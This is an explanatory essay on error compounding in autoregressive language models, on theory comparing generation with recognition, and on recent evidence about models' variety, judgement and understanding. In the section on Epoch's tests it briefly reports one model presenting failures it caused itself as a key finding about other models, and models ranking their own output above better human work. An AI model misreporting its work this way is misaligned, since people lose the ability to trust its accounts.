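Yann LeCun, one of the designers of LeNet-5, has long argued that next-token prediction cannot work for long answers. The Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces the posts in which he set out the argument. Let e be the probability that a generated token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

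$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens all correct | 1,000 tokens all correct | Length at which half of answers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 tokens |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 tokens |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 tokens |

LeCun accepted that training can make e smaller but said it cannot eliminate the problem. He held this view for years. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes a talk he gave in September 2025, and Brown University (2026) reports that at an event in April 2026 he was still calling for a new approach, based on systems that predict how the world will respond to an action.

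The formula can also support optimism. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to work out how long a task a model can complete. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a short test, but it makes the achievable length ten times greater. So even if the formula is right, it sets no fixed limit on length, provided reliability improves as fast as answers get longer.

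According to Miranda (2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*), the argument that errors compound exponentially in autoregressive models assumes that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers from one. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

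It is also unclear what counts as an error. In open-ended writing, an unusual word normally leads to a different but acceptable text. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, objects that text can depart from the training data without becoming incoherent or false. The formula fits a long calculation or a computer program much better than a story.

### Does the error rate stay the same?

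Independence turns out to matter less than it seems. The rule that splits a text into tokens also splits the probability of getting everything right. If e_t is the probability of a mistake at position t when everything before it was correct, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-e_t)$$

and this holds whether or not errors are independent. If e_t never falls below some fixed level, the product shrinks exponentially and LeCun is right. If it keeps falling, the outcome can be completely different. With an error rate of 1% at the first token, 0.5% at the second, 0.33% at the third and so on, 1,000 tokens are all correct 93% of the time, and a million tokens 87% of the time. The real disagreement is about whether context makes later tokens easier, and whether a model can recover.

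Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that it does make most of them easier. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. These key tokens carry the facts and the logic, while grammar and nearby words settle most of the others. They propose

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

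where k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate and e_non is the much smaller error rate of the rest. If 90 of 1,000 tokens are key ones with a 1% error rate and the rest are always right, the whole text is correct 40% of the time. That is far better than 0.004%.

But if the share of key tokens stays at 9%, a text of 10,000 tokens has 900 of them, and the probability falls to 0.01%. The decay is slower but still exponential. It stops being exponential only if k, the number of key tokens, grows more slowly than the text, perhaps because a long argument needs only a limited number of crucial decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and say nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one test. The 9% figure doesn't support it, because a constant share means k grows in proportion to the text.

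Arbuzov and colleagues also cite majority voting as evidence against uniform compounding. If a model solves a school maths problem several times and a program takes the most common answer, accuracy can rise by up to 17.9 percentage points on one test. But this evidence is weak, because voting could still help with a constant error rate if failed attempts scattered over many wrong answers while successful ones agreed. The result does show that errors often differ from one attempt to the next.

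### Experiments on a model's own mistakes

During training, a language model predicts the next token of text that people wrote. When it generates, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and for years many believed it made generated text steadily worse.

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), He, Zhang and colleagues tested whether errors accumulate when a language model continues its own text. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue openings from real articles and openings it had generated itself. If errors accumulate, the continuations of its own openings should be worse, and the gap should widen as the openings get longer. Human raters scored 250 continuations for each condition on a scale from 0 to 5. With openings of 60 tokens after the initial prompt, quality averaged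 3.61 for continuations of real text and 3.59 for continuations of the model's own. Consistency with the opening averaged 3.93 and 3.80. These gaps, about 1% and 3%, did not clearly grow between 20 and 60 tokens.

He and colleagues then deliberately damaged the openings. Replacing 30% of the tokens with random ones lowered an automatic quality score by about 10%. When they shuffled the words of an opening and let the model continue, its text improved with distance from the shuffled part. This is direct evidence of recovery, at least in style and grammar. The test cannot detect a false statement that the model repeats fluently, and He and colleagues note that a model that ignored context entirely would pass.

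Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion three years later. They had the small GPT-2 continue 20,000 openings up to a length of 512 tokens. They used a copy of GPT-2 further trained on Wikipedia as a substitute for the true next-token probabilities. Suppose the average error per step is ε when the preceding text is real. Over T steps, the total error should lie between Tε, if mistakes don't affect later steps, and T²ε, if every mistake makes all later steps worse. They found that the total grew almost as fast as the square of the length.

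The curve had that shape, but the extra error was modest. Compared with no accumulation at all, the excess was 61% when the program always took the most probable token and 70% with beam search, which keeps the five most probable sequences at each step. The upper bound would allow hundreds of times the error. Choosing tokens slightly more randomly reduced the excess to 25% with the same network. A large part of the excess therefore came from how the program chose tokens, which led the model into loops.

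The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. He and colleagues used random sampling and looked at short texts, while Arora and colleagues looked at texts several times longer, in which a small effect can build up. Both used models that are tiny by present standards, so their results are weak evidence of how current systems behave over thousands of steps.

### Long tasks in 2025 and 2026

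Sinha and colleagues designed a task made of trivial steps, so that only its length makes it difficult. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models they tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But when it had to answer without working anything out first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

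The error rate rose as the task went on, which is worse than the constant rate LeCun's formula assumes. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen proportion of wrong totals. Even with a flawless history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. The more errors they inserted, the lower accuracy fell. Larger models had the same weakness. A likely reason is that a language model learns to continue text in the way it has been going, and a history full of mistakes is most naturally followed by another mistake.

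Models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, often called thinking models, did not show this effect and could complete far more steps in one turn. Without reasoning first, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps, while R1, its thinking version, completed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100. Sinha and colleagues normally report the length at which half of the attempts succeed. If 2,100 is that length for GPT-5, a constant error rate would be about one in 3,000 steps. Each step takes at least one token and usually many, so the rate of fatal errors per token would be lower still.

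Evidence from realistic work is harder to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluator METR, estimated the length of task that an AI agent completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a human. That length had been doubling about every 207 days. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the results fit a constant risk of failure per minute of human work, which is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Under that formula, the task length for 80% success should be about a third of the length for 50%. METR measured between a quarter and a sixth.

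Ord later concluded that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the data cannot establish this. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 10% risk of failure per minute and the other half a constant 1%. The average risk starts at 5.5% per minute. After 30 minutes, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, and the average among the remaining attempts is 1.6%, so the risk appears to fall although it never changes for any task. The average could follow the same curve even if the risk rose within each task.

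Zhao also ran four experiments with two open thinking models on a task whose steps a program could check. Each experiment compared accuracy on the same opening steps in a shorter and a longer version of the task. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the opening steps in all four, before any of the extra steps could have gone wrong. The largest part of the drop came from the longer lists the models had to read, though these accounted for only about half of it on the second model. When the lists were held fixed, asking for more steps made little difference to the first model's accuracy but still lowered the second's. A longer task can therefore make each step harder for reasons unrelated to earlier mistakes, and a formula with a single e leaves this out.

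### Can a model recover?

The no-recovery premise is partly true. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) states that once a model has produced a token, the token stays in the text and influences everything after it. Oregon State University's *Exploration 5.1* gives the example of a request for a sentence whose sixth word is "flabbergast". By the fifth word, the model may have written an opening that "flabbergast" cannot follow, and it cannot go back and rewrite it. In diffusion, by contrast, every pixel can still change until the last step.

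A model that cannot erase a mistake can still correct it later, as a person does when speaking, and this matters whenever only the final answer counts. METR's staff read transcripts of failed attempts and found that newer agents adapted to their mistakes much more often than an older version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed.

Miranda suggests modelling recovery with two states, on track and off track. Suppose a model on track goes wrong with probability 1% at each step, and a model off track recovers with probability 10%. In the long run the share of time on track is

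$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.01} \approx 91\%$$

and it stays there however long the answer is. Without recovery, the figure after 1,000 steps is 0.004%. Miranda proposes fitting both models to real systems but reports no results yet, so the 10% here is only an illustration.

A program that checks the work can greatly reduce the number of tokens needed, even if the model can't detect its own mistakes. At an error rate of 1% per token, generating whole 1,000-token texts until one is entirely correct would take about 23,000 attempts, or 23 million tokens. If a perfect checker can instead test each block of 100 tokens before the model continues, each block takes 2.7 attempts on average, and the whole text takes about 2,700 tokens. The total then grows in proportion to the length of the text. This requires a checker that works on unfinished pieces, which exists for formal proofs and some kinds of code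 but not for essays.

In the 2024 interview, LeCun also predicted that systems that plan an answer before giving it would appear within a few years, but that their design would be "extremely different" from that of language models that generate one token at a time. The thinking models of 2025 do work through a problem before answering, but they do it by generating more tokens, still one at a time.

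## Whether producing valid output is harder than recognising it

A program that checks a model's output helps only if checking is easier than generating. Two bodies of theory address how the difficulty of the two tasks compares. Their main results seem to conflict, but both hold because the generator's task differs between them. According to the first, a trained language model generates errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges whether a text is valid. According to the second, a program can learn to produce valid sentences of an unknown language without ever identifying the language.

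### A generator used as a classifier

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) divide a finite set of plausible texts into a valid set V and an error set E. The training data come from a distribution p that contains only valid texts, so none of the model's errors are copied from the data. The trained model has its own distribution p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E.

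The matching recognition task is to answer "Is it valid?". Half of the test items are valid texts drawn from p, and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to accept a text x if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and to reject it otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of test items that this classifier gets wrong, then

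$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more invalid outputs than valid ones. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the texts it accepts and the share of real text that those texts make up.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately:

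- **Errors that it accepts.** Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates an accepted one with a probability above 1/|E|. These errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
- **Valid texts that it rejects.** Twice their share of the test equals the share of real text that falls below the threshold. The model's own probability below the threshold differs from that share by δ. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of it, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

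Training on cross-entropy tends to make δ small. Suppose the accepted texts make up 60% of real text, but the model gives them 70% of its probability. Scaling their probabilities down a little would then lower the loss. The slope of the loss under this scaling equals δ, which is 0.1 here. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore has a δ of zero, if the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

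The bound can be nearly exact, as when a model guesses a person's birthday it has never seen. Suppose it guesses uniformly among 365 dates, of which one is right and 364 are wrong. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the correct date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. It accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364 = 363/364, or 99.725%, and the true error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

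The factor of two arises partly because the two error rates are on different scales. A blind guess is wrong half the time on a balanced yes-or-no test, but nearly always wrong when there are hundreds of dates to choose from.

The inequality also implies only that a calibrated model that rarely generates errors must be a good classifier. A good classifier can still generate many errors. The mixture that produces static 99 times out of 100 has an err of about 99% and an err_iiv close to zero, and its δ of about 0.99 accounts for the difference. The err_iiv term describes a classifier built from the model itself, so a separate program trained only to recognise valid texts might do better.

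### Which errors to expect

Spelling follows patterns that a network can learn, so a model can distinguish "Greetings" from "Greatings", and the bound is compatible with it generating almost no spelling mistakes. Other errors arise because the model is a poor fit for the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind", but in both cases it uses only the words "out of" to predict the next word. If it outputs "her" with probability q and "his" otherwise, it is wrong with probability 1 − q in the sentence about the woman and q in the sentence about the man, so its average error rate across the two is one half whatever q is.

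Birthdays are different, because they follow no pattern and a better design would not help. For such facts, the error rate depends on how many of them occur only once in the training data. Let N be the number of training examples and sr the singleton rate, the share of those examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the data. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

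where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. If 20% of birthday examples are singletons and there are 100 million examples, a calibrated model gets at least about 18% of birthday questions wrong. The result is weaker for small datasets, and with a million examples the guaranteed minimum is only 7.7%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that nearly reaches the bound. It memorises every answer it has seen and guesses uniformly on the other questions. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 20.1%.

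The link between singletons and errors comes from an old estimate by Alan Turing. A singleton is a training example whose question appears nowhere else in the data, so its question would be new if that example were set aside. Since the examples are interchangeable, the share of singletons estimates the chance that the next question will be new. If five of ten examples give Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's and two each give a different person's, about one question in five should be about someone new. The data contain no information about that person's birthday. The article's supplement points out that one can even imagine picking the date after training.

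According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed this relationship. It also fits the fact that models rarely get capital cities wrong, since those appear in the data many times. It fits references to books and articles less well, because invented references have been a prominent problem even though most publications are mentioned in several places. These errors don't contradict a lower bound, but they mean that a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy. Kalai and colleagues suggest that they occur because a network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

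### How abstention avoids the bound

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, gives two examples of models that never make errors, one that always answers "I don't know" and one that only recites its error-free training data. Both have a large δ, so the bound does not rule them out.

In one example, 90% of the training answers about someone's birthday give the date and 10% are "I don't know", which counts as valid. A model that always abstains gives "I don't know" a probability of 100% instead of 10%, so δ is 0.9. Its classifier rejects the correct date, so 2 err_iiv is also 0.9, and the bound drops below zero. A calibrated model that doesn't know the date would match the training data by abstaining 10% of the time. It would spread the other 90% evenly over 365 dates, so 89.8% of its answers would be wrong.

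Adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough to prevent hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact. When the model lacks the answer, it also has to abstain more often than it would by imitating the text, and later stages of training can teach it to do so. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

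Abstaining can reduce correct answers as well as errors. On 4,326 short factual questions, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2%, got 20.8% wrong and got 16.0% right, while o4-mini declined 2.6%, got 76.8% wrong and got 20.6% right.

### Generating from an unknown language

In 1967 Mark Gold described a game in which a learner tries to identify a language from examples. A language here can be any infinite set of strings or numbers. An opponent secretly picks a language from a list that the learner knows, then reveals its members one at a time, in any order, so that every member eventually appears. After each member, the learner guesses the language and gets no feedback. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is correct.

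*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the same game but requires the learner to produce a member of the language that has not yet appeared. The learner succeeds if all its outputs are valid from some point on.

Suppose the list contains the set of all integers and, for each integer i, the set of integers from i upwards. An opponent can stop any learner from identifying the language:

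1. The opponent reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner names "0 upwards". The learner must do so eventually, since that could be the answer.
2. The opponent then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner names "−1 upwards".
3. The opponent repeats this with −2, −3 and so on. If the learner keeps responding, the numbers revealed cover all the integers, and the learner has been wrong infinitely often. If it stops responding at some stage, it fails on the language the opponent is revealing then.

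Generation is trivial with the same list. The learner adds one to the largest number listed so far, and the result is valid whichever language the opponent picked.

Gold showed that identification fails even for the regular languages, the patterns that a machine with fixed memory can check. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation succeeds for every countable collection, one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Generation is difficult because there may be no obviously safe output. If each language is an evenly spaced sequence of numbers plus an arbitrary finite set of strays, the examples so far might all be strays.

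Their method is to look for what they call critical languages. A language is critical if it fits all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier language on the list that also fits. Take a list in which language n is the multiples of n, and suppose the opponent has picked the even numbers but has so far revealed only 12, 24, 36 and so on up to 144. Among the first twelve languages, six fit:

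| Language that fits | Lies inside every earlier one that fits? |
|---|---|
| Multiples of 1 | Yes, there are no earlier ones |
| Multiples of 2 | Yes |
| Multiples of 3 | No, 3 is not a multiple of 2 |
| Multiples of 4 | No, 4 is not a multiple of 3 |
| Multiples of 6 | No, 6 is not a multiple of 4 |
| Multiples of 12 | Yes |

The method uses the last critical language and outputs 156, which is valid even though the learner has the wrong language. In general, the opponent must eventually reveal members that rule out every earlier language that does not contain the true one. After that, the true language is critical, and every later critical language on the list is contained in it. The method considers one more language from the list at each step, so it eventually reaches the true language and its outputs stay valid from then on, though the learner can never tell when that has happened.

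This theorem now has a computer-checked proof. *GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026) is a library, written in the proof language Lean, that covers 30 papers on the game. Of 405 claims, the library fully covers 217 and partially covers 82, while 14 turned out to be inconsistent or contradicted as stated.

### Why the list matters

If the opponent may pick any infinite set of whole numbers, of which there are uncountably many, generation becomes impossible. The opponent can make each new example larger than every number either player has named, so none of the generator's new numbers is ever in the set.

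The same is true of birthdays that follow no pattern. Suppose there are infinitely many people and every assignment of dates to them is possible. Whenever the generator states a new person's birthday, the opponent can make the statement false by giving that person a different date. But if "I don't know this person's birthday" is a valid sentence for everyone, the generator can always produce that instead. Abstention therefore makes error-free output possible in both theories.

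Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit*, found the exact condition under which a collection of languages, countable or not, can be generated in the limit. It must be possible to assign each language a finite set of its own members, called a witness. The witnesses must be chosen so that, after any finite set of examples, all the languages that contain those examples and whose witnesses have already appeared share infinitely many members, if there are any such languages. The generator can then pick a new shared member without knowing which language is the true one.

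Generation also differs from classification in how problems combine. *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025) gives two collections of languages that each allow generation in a strong sense, but whose union does not.

### Producing the full range

In the example with multiples of 12, the generator ignored most of the even numbers. With some lists, the generator moves to smaller and smaller languages, so its outputs are valid but cover a vanishing share of the true language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared this to mode collapse in GANs, and asked whether a generator could avoid it without producing errors.

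Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, let the learner output a whole set of strings and required that set to match the unseen part of the language exactly. For countable collections, they proved that this is possible if and only if identification is possible. The reason is that a set that exactly matches one language can't also match another. In the integer example, the generator must leave out the negative numbers if the language is "0 upwards" and include them if it is all the integers, so the opponent who defeats every identifier also defeats this generator.

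Allowing the generator to miss finitely many members helps a little. One example is the collection containing the set of all positive whole numbers and every set that lacks exactly one of them. Identification is impossible because a number that has not appeared may still appear later. But a generator can offer everything except the smallest number it has not yet seen. Eventually its output either matches the language exactly or leaves out one valid number. The integer example and the regular languages remain impossible under the looser rule.

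Training sets are not much like examples presented in the worst possible order by an opponent, so Kalavasis and colleagues considered random samples in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024). They showed that, for any collection that a learner cannot identify, still no next-token generator can achieve both validity and full coverage. If full coverage is not required, the chance of failure can fall exponentially as the number of samples grows. If the learner also receives examples labelled as invalid, it can achieve both validity and full coverage for every countable collection. In the integer example, it is enough to learn that 0 is in the language and −1 is not. They suggest that human feedback after pretraining may help language models for a similar reason.

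Less demanding kinds of coverage are possible without such feedback. In *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) put the strings of a language in a fixed order and measured the share of the first n strings that the generator produces as n grows. They found a method that eventually produces only valid strings and covers at least half of the language in the long run. Half is the best possible guarantee, since the opponent can reveal about half of the strings before even a fully informed generator gets to them. This result is consistent with the impossibility results, because a generator that covers half of the language may still miss infinitely many strings. The measure also counts everything the generator produces over an endless game, not what it could produce at one moment.

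A generator that covers half of a language overall can still skip ever longer runs of neighbouring strings, such as everything on certain topics. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, instead required good coverage in every sufficiently large region. When the strings lie along a line, the best coverage that can be guaranteed depends on the collection of languages and can be any value from zero to one half. When they lie in a space of two or more dimensions, as they do in the numerical representations that language models use, there may be no single best generator, because doing as well as possible on one language can mean doing worse on another.

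### How many examples it takes

Eventual success may take a very long time. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that if the list of candidate languages is finite, some fixed number of examples is always enough for generation. Identification has no such guarantee. Suppose the list consists of two languages, one containing all strings and the other containing all strings of even length. No number of even-length examples can settle which language they come from, but a generator can produce a valid unseen string from the start, because every even-length string belongs to both languages.

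The number of examples needed can still be enormous. If two languages share exactly 1,000 strings, the opponent can reveal those first, leaving no new string that is valid in both, so at least 1,001 examples are necessary. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *Language Generation in the Limit*, used this idea to show that for regular languages the number can grow as a double exponential in the number of languages on the list. With just four languages, each checkable by a machine whose size is a fixed multiple of 20 states, 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ examples, a number with 3,011 digits, may be too few.

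For context-free grammars, which are rules that can describe nested structures such as matching brackets, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient number of examples, even for two languages. Arenas and colleagues showed how to turn any computer program into two grammars that share exactly 2ᵗ strings if the program stops after t steps. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient number of examples, we could use it to determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved no general method can do. These grammars are worst cases built for the proof, so English may not need as many examples. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem cannot by itself explain why language models learn from the amount of text they have.

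### Three meanings of "generate"

The apparent conflict comes from using one word for three tasks:

| Task | Who chooses the subject | Difficulty compared with recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Produce something valid | The generator | Can be easier, because it can stay with safe cases |
| Produce the full range | Nobody, since everything counts | As hard as identifying the language, if coverage must be exact |
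| Answer this question correctly | The user | At least as hard for a calibrated model, apart from the small terms in the bound |

A recogniser has to judge whatever text it receives. Peyrichou notes that even in formal grammars, generation can become as hard as recognition, or harder, when the output has to meet tight constraints. A request for one person's birthday imposes such a constraint. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extended their theorem to prompts, but their generator only has to continue the prompt in some valid way. "I don't know" may be a valid reply to a question about a birthday, even though it doesn't give the date.

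## What open-ended generation still lacks

The original claim that neural networks recognise well but generate badly is no longer true. In autumn 2026, AI models proved theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades, and a proof is an open-ended output because many proofs of the same theorem would be acceptable. The remaining complaints are narrower and concern how varied the models' output is, how well models judge quality, and whether they understand what they produce.

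### Proofs of long-open problems

On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without making random choices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the best earlier method of this kind was slower only by a factor of α(n), which grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any network anyone could build. The result makes little practical difference, but it settled a problem that had been open for decades. The three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They checked the argument,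 then simplified and clarified it.

On the same day, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture by Leslie Valiant about the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with every minus sign turned into a plus. Determinants are easy to compute. Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent of an n × n table grows faster than any fixed power of n. Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of the form

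$$e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

for some constant c > 0. This outgrows every power of n, because nᵏ equals e^(k log n). OpenAI's bound has an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. Both proofs come with Lean code that certifies them.

According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models days earlier to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Lean's checks keep errors from building up over that length.

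People had posed all these problems long before, and people also did the rewriting in the spanning-tree paper. The proofs are therefore little evidence of whether a model can choose a good question or explain an answer well.

### Variety

A proof only has to be found once, so it doesn't matter if a model would give the same one every time. It does matter for slogans and stories. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and used 100 of them to test how varied models' answers are. Each of the 25 language models in their main results answered every request 50 times, with random sampling. Another network then converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle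 between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same family gave the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

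Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs only as a guide to the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, show how much this matters. Any two sensible answers to one request share a topic, and usually a language and a style. They went back to the original models' answers and picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways:

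| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs from one model | 81% | 61.2% |
| Different ideas, as labelled by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, as grouped by a clustering program | 61% | 32% |

The top row comes from a sampling method intended to increase variety. Ordinary pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some repetition is real, but much less than comparing 0.8 with 0.1 suggests. The lowest similarities between different models are around 0.71, which is about typical for two different ideas.

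Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each write 50 metaphors about time. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. At that rate, two answers drawn at random would both use a river about 65% of the time. The older models used one in 90.2% of their answers. However, time drew some of the least varied answers of the study's 12 topics.

None of this shows that models' answers are less varied than people's. People have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but didn't use them because they suspected that most came from language models.

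Better prompts help somewhat. Across the 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that could be classified. Prompts to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, reduced this to about 35%. The effective number of ideas, which would be 4 if four ideas were equally common, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Rewording seems to spread answers more evenly over ideas the models already use, without clearly adding new ones. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the less common metaphors were any good.

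### Judgement

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the requirements it sets for its employees. The best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

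Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it, so the 65% figure isn't the share of the work that was usable. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement or picking up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to work from, but its chart was cluttered. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about those models.

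*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round in November. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

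This preference limits how much a model can gain from extra attempts. If one draft in ten is good enough, ten independent drafts have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of including at least one good one. But a model that can't tell which draft is good and picks at random still succeeds only 10% of the time.

Epoch is a single organisation and 11 tasks are few, but other tests have given similar results. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added more open-ended tasks to its tests. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The same article reports that METR rates the newest models "borderline above the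 bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile exactly, but both suggest that the models are still weak at such tasks and improving.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid freelance work such as graphic design, architecture, animation and audio. Human evaluators compare each AI result with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5, an earlier model than Fable 5.2, did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index first appeared. Professionals still did better on about five projects in six.

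### Understanding

Someone who writes a good story can normally answer questions about it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that this need not hold for generative models, because they learn directly to produce expert-like output. In some experiments, a model generated an answer to a task and also tried to pick the right answer from a list. In others, it answered questions about a text or image that a model had generated. The models often matched or beat people at generating but did worse at choosing and answering, though results varied by task and between text and images.

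The language models in those tests were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the measured size of the gap is out of date. In the image tests, one system drew the pictures and different systems answered questions about them, so a gap could mean only that the drawing system was better at its task than the others were at theirs. A fairer test would use one model that both draws and reads images.

The paradox is compatible with the theorem by Kalai and colleagues that a calibrated model with few errors must classify well. The theorem's classifier uses the probabilities the model assigns to texts, while the paradox concerns the model's written answers to questions. A model could give valid texts much higher probabilities than invalid ones and still answer questions about them badly.

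Models have more recently shown signs of the same weakness when judging work. GPT-6 Astra misread the results of an experiment it had set up, and the models in Epoch's second round ranked their own output too highly. Either error could come from poor understanding or poor taste.

### Generating an answer and verifying it

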